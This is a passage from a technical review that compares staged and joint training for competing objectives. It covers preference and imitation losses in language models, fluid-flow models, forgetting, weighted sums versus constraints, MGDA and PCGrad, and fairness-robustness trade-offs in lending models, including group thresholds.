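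Fernando and colleagues prove that for some datasets, training on one of these losses and then the other leaves the final model's weighted loss at least a constant amount above the lowest possible. This holds for every weight $\lambda$ strictly between 0 and 1 and any sufficiently large number of steps, so training longer does not remove the gap.

Their proof uses one prompt for each goal and a model with a single parameter. The losses simplify to

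$$L_{\text{DPO}}=\ln\left(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\right),\qquad L_{\text{SFT}}=\ln\left(1+e^{-\theta/2}\right)$$

The preference loss falls as $\theta$ decreases, and the imitation loss falls as $\theta$ increases. With equal weights, the weighted loss is lowest at $\theta=-5$. A long preference stage takes $\theta$ below −10, and an equally long imitation stage then takes it above 0, where the weighted loss is more than 0.25 above its minimum. Any further imitation steps raise the weighted loss more. The two prompts are different, so no label contradicts another, and the goals conflict only because they share the parameter.

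The theorem shows that such datasets exist, but not that most datasets behave this way. It also applies only when the second stage trains for the second goal alone, with no replay or constraint to preserve the first.

Their alternative, ALRIGHT, is the random alternation described earlier, with $\lambda$ as the chance of a preference step. For the same simplified kind of model, they prove that its expected gap after $T$ steps is at most a constant times $\ln T/\sqrt{T}$, whatever the data. Going from 10,000 steps to a million cuts this limit to about a seventh.

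A second method, MAXRIGHT, chooses the goal that is further behind. It compares

$$\lambda\left(L_{\text{DPO}}-L^*_{\text{DPO}}\right)\quad\text{and}\quad(1-\lambda)\left(L_{\text{SFT}}-L^*_{\text{SFT}}\right)$$

and takes a step on the larger. The starred values are the lowest losses reachable when training for one goal alone, so the developer has to run those two trainings first. Suppose the preference loss is 0.2 above its best value and the imitation loss 0.3 above. With $\lambda=0.5$, MAXRIGHT trains on the sample answers. With $\lambda=0.75$, it trains on the preferences.

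### What alternation gained

Fernando and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters. In the sequential version, they trained it on sample answers written by GPT-4 and then on preferences. "Mixing" minimises a weighted sum of the two losses at every step. The table shows results for three weights on the preference goal. It gives the percentage accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and the *win rate*, the percentage of prompts for which GPT-4 Turbo preferred the model's answer to the one people had chosen. For the sequential version, they divided the passes through the data between the two goals in the same proportions.

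| Method | MMLU, 0.25 | MMLU, 0.5 | MMLU, 0.75 | Win rate, 0.25 | Win rate, 0.5 | Win rate, 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 73.2 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 57.2 | 65.6 | 59.4 |
| Mixing | 73.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 | 81.9 | 84.2 | 88.4 |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7 | 72.7 | 75.5 | 88.3 | 85.8 | 87.3 |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4 | 73.4 | 74.2 | 86.6 | 86.1 | 83.8 |

Joint training beats sequential training by up to 31 points in win rate and up to nearly 3 points on MMLU. The win-rate advantage is large at all three weights, but on MMLU each joint method scores below sequential training at one of them.

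Sequential training did surprisingly badly on win rate, given that preference training came last. One explanation is that the win rate partly measures what the first stage taught. The sample answers came from GPT-4 and the judge was a closely related model, so the judge may favour answers in that style. In a published example, a sequentially trained model was asked what goes in a tackle box and answered "Lures for fish. And stuff." The jointly trained models gave full lists.

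The comparison also favours the joint methods because only they used early stopping. They stopped training once they reached a target trade-off taken from an earlier ALRIGHT run, while sequential training always ran to the end.

On Pythia-1B, a smaller research model, Fernando and colleagues trained on preferences first. The final models leaned towards the sample answers even after five passes through the preference data and only one through the sample answers. Mixing avoided this but took over 50% longer than sequential training and used over 35% more of the graphics processor's capacity. On Llama-3-8B, it took up to 58% longer. ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT achieved similar or better results than mixing. They needed little or no more time or processor capacity than sequential training because each step trains on only one loss.

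Alternating between two goals can stand in for joint training if the training switches often enough. To save time, MAXRIGHT can measure both losses only occasionally, reusing the old values in between. When it measured both at every step, the model stayed close to the best compromise. With measurements only every 1,000 steps, the model swung back and forth between the goals, much as it would in sequential training.

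### Simulations and measurements

In the fluid-flow experiments by Rautela and colleagues, joint training always had the best average over simulations and laboratory measurements. The experiments also show more clearly how much training each approach uses. They trained networks of 17.5 and 48.2 million parameters on four systems, such as flow around a cylinder or a wing section. Both approaches saw the same number of batches from each source. Sequential training made 10,000 updates on simulations and then 10,000 on measurements, while joint training made only 10,000 updates, each using one batch from each source.

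With the two sources weighted equally, the joint model's average error was 39 to 58% lower than that of the best alternative. The joint model usually did better with unequal weights too. Across the eight settings and three measures of error, it had the lowest error in all 24 comparisons at every tested weight on simulations from 0.2 to 0.8, in 22 at a weight of 0.1, and in 21 at 0.9.

The staged model predicted the measurements better in six of the eight settings, where the joint model's error on them was 3% to 51% higher. The joint model's error on simulations was 60% to 87% lower in all eight settings, so neither model was better on both goals in those six. For the larger network on the wing section, joint training raised the error on measurements by 3% and cut the error on simulations by 61%, a trade most developers would accept. On the cylinder, joint training had the lower root-mean-square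 error on both sources, but the staged model had the lower relative error on the measurements.

In six of the eight settings, training on simulations and then measurements gave a lower error on measurements than training on measurements alone, though with twice as many updates. Rautela and colleagues also selected the saved version of each model by its error on measurements, which favours the final goal. They did not test staged training with replay, so the large losses on simulations occurred without that protection against forgetting.

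The damage was especially clear for pressure. The simulations include pressure but the laboratory did not measure it, so nothing in the second stage could correct the pressure predictions as they drifted. The joint model's pressure error was 52 to 87% lower than the staged model's.

### A gap that remains without forgetting

Preventing forgetting may not be enough to match joint training. Hess and colleagues, who kept a copy of the network after each of four stages, can separate the loss from forgetting from the benefit of seeing the data together. They tested how well a simple classifier could use each network's features. These are the accuracies on two sets of photographs with 100 classes each:

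| Training | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| One part of the data after another | 64.6% | 78.3% |
| The same, with all four copies available | 70.4% | 80.6% |
| All data so far at every stage | 74.3% | 82.8% |
| All data from the start | 75.2% | 83.7% |

On CIFAR-100, keeping the copies recovers the 5.8 points lost to forgetting, and training on the data together adds another 3.9. On ImageNet-100, the two effects are about equal, at 2.3 and 2.2 points. The last difference, about 0.9 points on both datasets, is between a network that went through all four stages and one trained on everything from scratch. Hess and colleagues attribute it to a loss of *plasticity*, meaning that a network learns less well after earlier training. A second stage that trains for both goals could have the same small drawback.

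The advantage of seeing the data together persisted with ImageNet-100 split into 8 or 12 parts, and with two methods that learn from images without labels. *Distillation*, which trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs, did about as well as the saved copies but did not close the rest of the gap. It preserves what the old network learned but can't supply features that the old network never formed.

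A smaller experiment with handwritten digits is more relevant to robustness. The first task was to tell odd digits from even ones in clean images, and the second was to tell digits below five from the rest in noisy images. Hess and colleagues then tested the networks on telling odd from even in noisy images, which neither task had included. Joint training did better than sequential training, even with the earlier copy available. The sequentially trained network had learned to handle noise in the second task, but this ability transferred less well to the first. Random noise is much easier to withstand than an attacker's changes, so the result is only suggestive for adversarial training.

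### When the second stage does no harm

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two preference goals in turn, in both orders, using four datasets. It found forgetting in some cases and improvement in others. The table gives the share of answer pairs for which the trained model preferred the better answer more strongly than the original model did. A score of 50% means no overall change.

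| First goal, then second goal | Dataset | Second goal after stage one | First goal after stage one | First goal after stage two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful | HH-RLHF | 38.1% | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| Helpful, then harmless | HH-RLHF | 41.1% | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| Verbose, then coherent | HelpSteer2 | 51.2% | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| Coherent, then verbose | HelpSteer2 | 45.3% | 66.0% | 57.0% |
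| Harmless, then helpful | PKU-SafeRLHF | 51.4% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Helpful, then harmless | PKU-SafeRLHF | 73.5% | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| Follows instructions, then honest | UltraFeedback | 84.3% | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| Honest, then follows instructions | UltraFeedback | 85.8% | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On UltraFeedback, training for either goal alone also achieved most of the other, so the second stage was much like more training for the first goal. On HH-RLHF, training for one goal made the model worse at the other, and the second stage undid part of the first. A developer could check for this conflict after the first stage, before deciding whether to protect its gains during the second. The check isn't fully reliable, because on PKU-SafeRLHF, training for helpfulness also made the model more harmless, but training for harmlessness afterwards still lowered helpfulness by ten points.

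On both datasets that pair helpfulness with harmlessness, training for harmlessness first scored higher on both goals than training for helpfulness first, though only by 0.5 to 2.4 points. The one-parameter example would not predict this. If the final stage always favoured its own goal, each order should have scored higher on the goal it trained last.

An average can also hide losses. When helpfulness fell by ten points on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average strength of the model's preference for the more helpful answer doubled, because large gains on some pairs outweighed losses on many others.

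In all eight runs, the gradients of the two goals were almost perpendicular, with average angles between 88° and 91°. The paper concludes that direct conflict is probably not the main cause of the forgetting. The angles are weak evidence for this, because the gradients have 84 million components and most pairs of directions in a space that large are nearly perpendicular. Curvature alone can also cause forgetting, even when the gradients aren't opposed. The experiment had no jointly trained model, so it can't show whether joint training would have outperformed even the cases without forgetting.

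### Orders that helped

Order helps most clearly when training adds goals gradually and continues to include the old ones. In *Sequential mastery of multiple visual tasks*, Davidson and Mozer (2019) trained a network to answer ten yes-or-no questions about images, such as whether they contain a red object, introducing one question at a time. Half of the training examples came from the newest question and the rest from earlier ones, until the network was 95% accurate on all of them. This was a gradual start to joint training rather than strict staging, because the old questions kept influencing the updates.

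For questions about colour and texture, the network that learned the ten questions one after another needed far fewer examples per question than one that learned them all at once. For questions about shape, the two needed about the same number. The comparison appears to leave out the later practice on old questions, so it doesn't show that the whole sequence took less training.

These benefits began only with the third question. The second took longer to learn than the first, and learning it caused the most severe forgetting. A developer with only two goals would stop there, before the benefits began. But the interference nearly disappeared when the first two questions concerned different properties, such as colour and shape, so two goals that rely on different features might avoid it.

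In *The Order Matters*, Keramati and Warschauer (2026) report a benefit from sequential training without replay. They trained a language model to grade five parts of school essays, one after another in the order the parts appear. This model scored higher on conclusions than one trained on all five parts in shuffled order (an F1 of 87% against 80%), the same on evidence, and lower on the statement of the writer's position (42% against 57%).

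There are two reasons to doubt that this shows an advantage of staging. First, the sequential model's score on opening paragraphs, the first part it learned, is identical to that of a model trained on openings alone, so Keramati and Warschauer may have measured it before the later stages could cause any forgetting. Second, the shuffled model scored only 7% on openings, below the untrained model's 14%, which suggests that something went wrong in its training.

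Larger comparisons without such problems favour joint training. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) trained models on text, image understanding and image generation, using a trillion tokens (small pieces of text or image). It tried all six orders of the three goals, and none matched joint training on visual tasks. Replaying 12.5% of the earlier data helped only slightly. In *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026), a language model learned three families of puzzles by trial and error, in two orders. Both orders gave lower accuracy on the weakest task than the paper's joint method, and their results differed noticeably from each other.

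The best order is also hard to predict. The one-parameter example suggested training for the more important goal last. But *Adapting Large Language Models via Multi-Task Learning* (2026) trained models to detect mental health problems, emotions and sentiment, and found that the main task may do better when it comes first. A developer may have to try several orders, and that extra work is a disadvantage of staging.

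### How close these goals are to fairness and robustness

The strongest similarity is that both goals often depend on the same parameters. *Synergy over Discrepancy* (2025) instead used a separate set of added parameters for each stage when it trained a language model to answer questions and summarise texts. Training in either order, or alternating between the stages after every pass through the data, gave results within 0.2 points of each other. Forgetting is therefore a risk for a developer who fine-tunes an adversarially trained network for fairness, because this can overwrite parameters that robustness depends on. The results have little bearing on a lender that cleans its files before training or sets approval thresholds afterwards, since those steps don't overwrite any parameters.

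Fernando and colleagues' theorem may apply better to a lender's model than to a language model. It assumes a simplified model in which the features are fixed and only their weights are trained. This is a form of logistic regression, which many fairness experiments use. But the theorem covers imitation and preference losses, not fairness penalties or losses on adversarial examples.

When Sun and colleagues trained jointly for fairness and robustness, the angle between the two gradients soon settled near 90° in most cases, much as it did for the preference goals. Both pairs of goals seem to conflict mildly on average. The preference results show that, with this level of conflict, a second stage of training can lead to either forgetting or improvement.

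These experiments differ from lending mainly in their data. In the studies of preferences and fluid flow, each goal has its own dataset, so switching goals removes the old examples from training. A lender can usually measure fairness and robustness on the same records. Rivas and Frank, for example, calculate both the adversarial loss and the gap between men's and women's scores from the same altered inputs. The lender can then keep checking the first goal during the second stage without storing extra data, so protecting that goal takes fewer resources than in most of these experiments.

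Joint training also takes less computation when both goals use the same data. Mixing was slow for language models because each step had to process two kinds of data. With fairness and robustness, once a developer has generated adversarial examples and run the model on them, adding a fairness penalty takes little more computation, so alternating between the goals would save much less.

The exception is when the second stage's data lack something needed for the first goal. If the lender's newer files don't record applicants' sex, the lender can't measure the gap between men and women during later training, just as the laboratory data couldn't be used to correct the predictions of pressure.

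## How should the two losses be combined?

A weighted sum of the two losses is a good default for joint training if the weights are tuned carefully, and more elaborate gradient methods have rarely beaten it in rigorous comparisons. Its main weakness is that no choice of weights can reach certain good compromises. Minimising one loss under a limit on the other can reach them, but the limit controls only the loss it applies to, which for fairness is usually a smooth substitute for the fairness measure itself.

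### Compromises that a weighted sum misses

Suppose the lender can choose among three models:

| Model | Robust error | Parity difference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.32 | 0.22 |

All three are Pareto-optimal. With weight $w$ on the parity difference, A scores $0.20+0.30w$, B scores $0.40+0.10w$ and C scores $0.32+0.22w$. A beats C whenever $w$ is below 1.5, and B beats C whenever $w$ is above 0.67. Every weight falls into at least one of these ranges, so the lender will never pick C. Its choice switches from A to B as $w$ passes 1.

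On a graph of the two measures, C lies above the straight line from A to B, which makes the trade-off curve *non-convex* there. A lender that is allowed to choose between models at random doesn't need C. If both models favour men, using A for a random half of the applicants and B for the rest gives a robust error of 0.30 and a parity difference of 0.20, both lower than C's.

If both losses are convex functions of the model's parameters, each Pareto-optimal model minimizes some weighted sum of them, as Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* For logistic regression, the ordinary loss, the adversarial loss and the squared difference between the groups' average raw scores are all convex. Turning the scores into probabilities before averaging them can make the loss non-convex, and so can using a neural network.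 *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) shows that weighted sums cannot always reach the whole trade-off curve, and gives exact conditions for when they can in models with relatively few parameters.

### Setting a limit on one loss

If the lender instead minimises robust error subject to a parity difference of at most 0.25, it picks C. In general, the developer minimises $L_1$ subject to $L_2\le\tau$, usually by alternating two updates, as Rivas and Frank do, one to the model and one to the multiplier $\lambda$:

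$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\nabla(L_1+\lambda L_2),\qquad \lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\;\lambda+\rho\,(L_2-\tau)\right)$$

In the earlier one-parameter example, the losses are $\theta^2$ and $(\theta-2)^2$. Suppose the second loss may be at most 1, $\rho$ is 0.2, and the model trains fully between updates of the multiplier. With $\lambda=0$, training ends at $\theta=0$, where the second loss is 4. The excess of 3 raises $\lambda$ to 0.6, which moves $\theta$ to 0.75. The next update raises $\lambda$ to 0.71 and moves $\theta$ to 0.83. The updates converge to $\theta=1$ and $\lambda=1$. Loosening the limit by a small amount would then reduce the first loss by about the final $\lambda$ times that amount.

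Training with a multiplier alone still can't reach C, because the multiplier only changes the weight in a weighted sum. While the weight is below 1, training picks A, which exceeds the limit, so the weight rises. Above 1, training picks B, which is well within the limit, so the weight falls again. Adding a penalty on the squared excess solves this. If that penalty has a weight of 50 and the multiplier is zero, A scores $0.20+50\times0.05^2=0.325$, C scores 0.32 and B scores 0.40, so training picks C. Rivas and Frank's parity budget includes a penalty of this kind.

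Limiting one quantity doesn't guarantee anything about the others. *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues, 2026) limits the difference between the groups' average losses, not their approval rates. Suppose a model gives the correct label a probability of 51% for every man, 90% for half of the women, and 29% for the other half. Both groups have an average loss of 0.67, but the model is right about every man and wrong about half of the women.

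They tested several ways to enforce the limit, using census records of 17,917 people in Oklahoma to predict whether each earned over $50,000. The two groups were white and non-white people. The table gives averages over ten runs on test data, with gaps in percentage points. The last column is the average of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Training method | Error | Parity difference | Average gap in error rates |
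|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness term | 20.9% | 19.6 | 31.0 |
| Fixed penalty on the accuracy gap | 21.1% | 18.2 | 28.2 |
| Limit, by switching | 21.2% | 20.6 | 33.6 |
| Limit, by multiplier and squared penalty | 24.4% | 11.6 | 22.8 |
| Same, with smoothed updates | 22.3% | 16.6 | 21.6 |

The switching method takes a step on the accuracy loss when the model is within the limit and a step on the fairness loss when it isn't. In the training curves, it satisfied the limit best, but its decisions were no fairer than those of the model without a fairness term, possibly because it satisfied only the stand-in for fairness. However, Kliachkin and colleagues say the method favoured accuracy over the limit, which doesn't fit the curves. They note that no existing algorithm is guaranteed to solve this kind of constrained problem for neural networks in general.

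A stand-in that resembles actual decisions reduces the risk. *APFEx* (Mondal, Ansari and Das, 2025) uses the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1. In the example from Yao and colleagues, three of four men and one of four women are approved, although both groups' scores average zero. Applying the tangent changes the averages to 0.32 for the men and −0.32 for the women, which reveals the gap. If approvals count as 1 and refusals as −1, the true averages are 0.5 and −0.5. Tripling the scores before applying it brings the stand-in almost exactly to these values, but the curve is then nearly flat except close to the threshold, so training has little slope to follow. The developer can also update the multiplier with the real approval gap, since that update needs no slope, and use the stand-in only to update the model.

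### Choosing a direction at every step

Gradient methods rebalance the losses at every training step. The *multiple-gradient descent algorithm* (MGDA) looks for a step that lowers both. It takes the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the two gradients:

$$\min_{0\le\alpha\le1}\left\|\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2\right\|^2$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to $\alpha$ is zero, so $(g_1-g_2)\cdot(\alpha g_1+(1-\alpha)g_2)=0$. Solving for $\alpha$ gives

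$$\alpha=\frac{(g_2-g_1)\cdot g_2}{\|g_1-g_2\|^2}$$

If the result is below 0, MGDA uses 0, and if it is above 1, MGDA uses 1. Otherwise, the vector $d$ has the same dot product with both gradients, so a small step along $-d$ lowers both losses equally.

Take $g_1=(1,0)$ and $g_2=(-0.5,1)$. Their dot product is −0.5, so they conflict. The formula gives $\alpha=1.75/3.25=0.54$ and $d=(0.31,0.46)$.

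PCGrad, short for "projecting conflicting gradients", removes from each gradient the part that works against the other:

$$g_1'=g_1-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_2\|^2}\,g_2=(0.8,\,0.4),\qquad g_2'=g_2-\frac{g_1\cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|^2}\,g_1=(0,\,1)$$

Each new vector is perpendicular to the other loss's original gradient, so to first order it no longer affects that loss. PCGrad then follows their sum. If the gradients don't conflict, it leaves them unchanged. The table shows how much each method lowers the losses, to first order and per unit of learning rate:

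| Method | Direction | Fall in first loss | Fall in second loss | Relative weight on $g_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (0.50, 1.00) | 0.50 | 0.75 | 50% |
| MGDA | (0.31, 0.46) | 0.31 | 0.31 | 54% |
| PCGrad | (0.80, 1.40) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 52% |

The plain sum lowers both losses here despite the conflict, but it fails when one gradient is much longer than the other. If $g_2$ were three times as long, the sum would be $(-0.5,3)$, which raises the first loss. MGDA's direction would be $(0.59,0.49)$, which still lowers both.

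With two losses, MGDA and PCGrad both use a weighted sum of the gradients, with weights that change from step to step. In the example, PCGrad's direction is $1.5g_1+1.4g_2$. Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) prove in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* that PCGrad always rescales the gradients in this way. If the gradients are equally long and not exactly opposed, both methods give the same direction as the plain sum. PCGrad also stays close to the plain sum when the gradients are nearly perpendicular, as Sun and colleagues found the fairness and robustness gradients usually were.

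Neither method lets the developer choose the compromise. In the one-parameter example, the gradients point in opposite directions everywhere between 0 and 2, so both methods stop once they reach that range. Starting from $\theta=-1$, MGDA moves to 0 and stays there, with the first goal fully achieved and the second ignored. Starting from 3, it ends at 2. Such points are *Pareto-stationary*, meaning no small step lowers both losses.

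Noise causes another problem, particularly for fairness, because a small batch of records may include few women. Suppose both true gradients are 1, but the measured fairness gradient is 3 in half of the batches and −1 in the other half. MGDA takes a step of 1 in the first case and doesn't move in the second, because the measured gradients conflict even though the true ones don't. Over many batches, it makes half the progress of a plain average of the two gradients, which the noise doesn't slow down.

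*Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) examines the tension between avoiding conflict, optimising well and generalising to new data. In the one-parameter example, avoiding conflict prevents MGDA from reaching the joint optimum at $\theta=1$. But not fully minimising the training loss can improve results on new data, because it limits overfitting. Kurin and colleagues think this effect may explain much of the success reported for gradient methods.

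### Do gradient methods beat tuned weights?

Two studies from 2022 found that specialized methods for combining losses don't consistently beat a plain, equally weighted sum. Kurin and colleagues tested MGDA, PCGrad and several other methods on images and simulated robot tasks. None consistently did better than the plain sum once it had standard protection against overfitting, such as stopping training early. PCGrad was about 35 times slower on CelebA, where the model predicts 40 attributes of each face. With 50 robot tasks, the plain sum took about 15 hours and PCGrad took over a week.

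Xin and colleagues trained translation models from English into two languages at once. For each pair of languages, they tried every combination of nine weightings and six learning rates to trace the trade-off curve. For French with Chinese and French with German, the gradient methods reached points on that curve but none beyond it, and in most runs their weights barely changed during training. For French with Romanian, which had much less data, weights of about 0.3 and 0.7 gave the best test results on both languages. The gradient methods did worse there because they stayed close to equal weights.

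With MGDA, computing separate gradients also slowed training from 11.5 steps per second to 4.8. Using a similar amount of computation for a model with four times as many layers improved the whole trade-off curve.

Kurin and colleagues found that equal weights were sufficient on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, although one loss was about ten times larger than the other. But on the same dataset, Xin and colleagues found that most of the best models gave the larger loss a weight below 0.2. A developer combining an adversarial loss with a much smaller fairness penalty should therefore not assume that equal weights will work.

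In reply, *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* argues that weighted sums miss parts of some trade-off curves, and its experiments suggest that gradient methods can find more balanced models. These findings are compatible with Xin and colleagues' results if their curves had no parts like the one around model C.

Recent papers continue to report gains from new methods. *Fantastic Multi-Task Gradient Updates and How to Find Them In a Cone* (2025) presents a method that beat separate models for each task by 5.13% on average, a higher average than any of the 12 other methods compared. *Delve into the Applicability of Advanced Optimizers for Multi-Task Learning* (2026) improved several gradient methods by changing how they work with the underlying optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates. It also found that Muon, a general-purpose optimiser, handles several tasks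 well by itself, which supports Xin and colleagues' view that basic training choices matter a lot.

A new method would have to beat the whole curve from a tuned sweep of weights, not just one weighted sum, to overturn the 2022 findings. Such sweeps take a lot of compute. *AutoScale* (2025) describes finding good weights with little compute as a major open challenge and proposes a way to do it within a single training run. The 2022 experiments included no fairness penalties or adversarial losses, so they are only indirect evidence about combining fairness and robustness.

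### Multi-objective methods for fairness

Du, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Pareto Trade-off between Fairness and Accuracy*, adapt MGDA so that the developer can choose the compromise by specifying a ratio between the fairness and accuracy losses. While the model is far from that ratio, their method, CPT, trains only on whichever loss is too high. Once the model is close, CPT applies MGDA to both losses and a third loss that penalises departures from the ratio. CPT also averages gradients over many batches to reduce noise.

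They measured each method's set of models by *hypervolume*, the area of all results that at least one model in the set beats, up to a fixed worst case. With a worst-case error of 0.5 and gap of 0.4, models A and B have a hypervolume of 0.050, and adding C raises it to 0.056. The tests covered toxic comments, with race as the protected attribute, and occupations, with gender:

| Method | Toxic comments | Occupations |
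|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| MGDA | 0.63 | 0.33 |
| EPO, an earlier method with a chosen ratio | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| CPT | 0.73 | 0.54 |

CPT's advantage is less clear in the accuracy and fairness figures. On occupations, the fairest weighted-sum model was 90.6% accurate with an equalized odds score of 7.38, where lower is fairer. Four of CPT's six models were worse on both measures. The other two were fairer but only 81.0% and 75.8% accurate. Hypervolume rewards a wide spread of models, and the weighted-sum models were all similar.

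On toxic comments, CPT did find compromises that the weighted sum missed. As the weight on fairness increased, the weighted-sum models jumped from 74.1% accuracy and a score of 5.14 to 50.8% accuracy, which is close to guessing, and a score of 0.11. CPT produced models with 70 to 72% accuracy and scores of 2.6 to 3.5. The jump resembles the one from A to B, but Du and colleagues tried only six settings, and weights between the last two might have produced models similar to CPT's.

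Tanji and colleagues treat each group's loss as a separate objective. In an inner problem, they train the model on a weighted sum of these losses, and in an outer problem, they adjust the weights to improve a chosen fairness measure. If the group losses are strongly convex, no other model can have a lower loss for one group without a higher loss for another. On 102 census datasets, their method's average unfairness was 0.295, compared with 0.318 to 0.347 for four simpler ways of choosing the weights. Average accuracy was about 76% for every method. The comparison shows that searching for weights helps, but not whether this method beats the usual alternatives, fairness penalties and constraints, which were not tested.

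APFEx is designed for combinations of attributes, such as race and gender together. It switches between projecting gradients, reweighting them and exploring when progress stalls. Mondal and colleagues report fewer fairness violations with competitive accuracy on four datasets. They prove convergence to Pareto-stationary points, which need not be Pareto-optimal when the losses are non-convex.

None of these methods has robustness as an objective. In *Balancing Fairness, Privacy, and Accuracy*, Ekanayake, Naghizade and Chan (2026) combine the three goals in a weighted sum and search for the weights on held-out data. To train for fairness and adversarial robustness jointly, Rivas and Frank use a constraint, and Sun and colleagues use a weighted sum. Neither method uses MGDA or PCGrad.

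### How tuning can decide a comparison

The effort spent on tuning can matter more than the method. On CelebA, four earlier papers reported errors between 8.71% and 9.99% for the same weighted-sum method. When Xin and colleagues tuned each method themselves, the errors were 9.23% for the weighted sum, 9.35% for PCGrad and 9.53% for MGDA. The 1.28-point spread between papers using the same method was about four times the 0.30-point spread between the three methods in Xin and colleagues' study.

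Repeating an experiment with several random seeds doesn't account for differences in tuning. Xin and colleagues simulated developers who each try only three learning rates, a factor of ten apart. The best result varied six to seven times as much between these developers as between seeds. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) compares its new method with seven others at their default settings, so some of its advantage could come from tuning.

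The same problem affects comparisons of joint and staged training. Suppose the two methods are equally good, and results across settings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one point. The best of 20 settings can be expected to score 1.9 points above the mean, and the best of three 0.8 points above. A researcher who tries 20 settings for joint training and three for staged training will therefore tend to find joint training about one point better, entirely because of the extra tuning. In the FR-Train comparison, Roh and colleagues tuned the joint method but not the cleaning stage.

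Giving sequential and joint training the same number of runs doesn't always make the comparison fair, because they have different things to tune. A pipeline that fine-tunes a robust model for fairness has four settings: two learning rates, the length of the second stage, and how strongly that stage preserves the robustness learned in the first. Trying three values of each makes 81 combinations, so a small budget will make this pipeline look worse than it is. A pipeline that only adjusts approval thresholds after training has an advantage, because it can try hundreds of thresholds on one trained model, while joint training needs a new run for every loss weight.

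To compare the two approaches fairly, researchers would give both the same total computation and tune each pipeline for its final result rather than stage by stage. They would choose settings on validation data and report results on separate test data. They would also show each method's whole trade-off curve, because the ranking of methods can depend on how much weight each objective gets. In Xin and colleagues' translation tests, for example, MGDA ranked above PCGrad when French counted for 90% of the score, but below it when French and Chinese counted equally.

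## When does a staged pipeline do as well or better?

A staged pipeline can match joint training when its first stage estimates each person's outcome accurately and its second stage only sets a decision threshold for each group. The best evidence is about fairness and accuracy. In *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, Cruz and Hardt (2023) trained 11,000 models and found none that clearly beat this method. They did not test attacks or corrupted data, and the few experiments that include them give mixed results for group thresholds.

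### One accurate model with separate thresholds

Cruz and Hardt paired four kinds of ordinary model with five fairness methods, two that change the data before training and three that act during training. Including the ordinary models on their own, they had 20 methods, and they trained each with 50 randomly chosen settings. Five of their six datasets come from a US census survey, with 0.6 to 2.3 million records each. The tasks include predicting a person's income or employment, with race as the protected attribute.

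Their staged method starts with the most accurate model. It then picks a threshold for each racial group to maximize accuracy while keeping the equalized odds gap below a chosen limit. Repeating the second step with different limits traces a trade-off curve from one trained model.

Earlier comparisons often made post-processing look worse than it is. Researchers usually required it to make error rates exactly equal but allowed the competing method a small gap, which reduces accuracy less. They also often applied the methods to different models, so a new method could perform better only because its underlying model was better.

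Cruz and Hardt removed the first problem by giving every method the same limit. For the second, they introduced *unprocessing*, which takes a model trained for fairness and chooses the group thresholds that maximise its accuracy, with no limit on the gap. Suppose an ordinary model A is 82% accurate with a gap of 0.20, and a fair model B is 79% accurate with a gap of 0.05, so neither is better on both goals. If unprocessing raises B's accuracy only to 81%, A probably has the better scores. The lender can then adjust A's thresholds until its gap is also 0.05. If A is still 80% accurate, it is the better model, because B is only 79% accurate at the same gap.

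In all 11 tests, the adjusted model matched or beat every other model at every level of fairness, within the 95% confidence intervals. The result held with four racial groups, with two, and on a medical survey of 49,075 people, though the intervals for the survey were wide.

On three of the five census tasks with four groups, the most accurate model after unprocessing had been trained with a fairness method rather than ordinary training. Cruz and Hardt suggest that some fairness methods benefit from much more computation. A developer who wants the best first stage may therefore have to try fairness methods too, even if the later stage only sets thresholds.

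Cruz and Hardt deliberately left out two popular datasets, COMPAS and German credit. They cite research that found measurement bias and leaked labels in COMPAS. German credit has only 1,000 records, dates from 1973 to 1975 and doesn't allow researchers to recover a person's sex accurately. Much of the evidence on combining fairness and robustness comes from COMPAS, including some results that favour joint training and some that favour thresholds.

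### Why thresholds can be enough

Suppose the lender knows each applicant's true chance of repaying, $r$. Approving an applicant is correct with probability $r$ and refusing is correct with probability $1-r$, so approving rather than refusing changes expected accuracy by $2r-1$. Without a fairness requirement, the lender should approve everyone with $r$ above 0.5.

To add equal opportunity, the lender can use a multiplier $\lambda$, as in constrained training. If women have the lower true-positive rate, approving a woman has an extra benefit and approving a man an extra cost:

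$$\text{women: } 2r-1+\frac{\lambda r}{q_w}>0,\qquad \text{men: } 2r-1-\frac{\lambda r}{q_m}>0$$

Here $q_w$ is the share of all applicants who are women and would repay, and $q_m$ is the same share for men. In the earlier example of 100 men and 100 women, $q_m$ is 60/200, or 0.3, and $q_w$ is 40/200, or 0.2. If $\lambda=0.1$ makes the two rates equal, the lender should approve women with $r$ above 0.4 and men with $r$ above 0.6.

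The best fair rule therefore depends only on $r$ and the applicant's sex. A first stage that estimates $r$ perfectly loses no information the second stage needs, even if the first stage ignores fairness. Hardt and colleagues proved that the resulting rule is nearly optimal when the estimates are nearly perfect.

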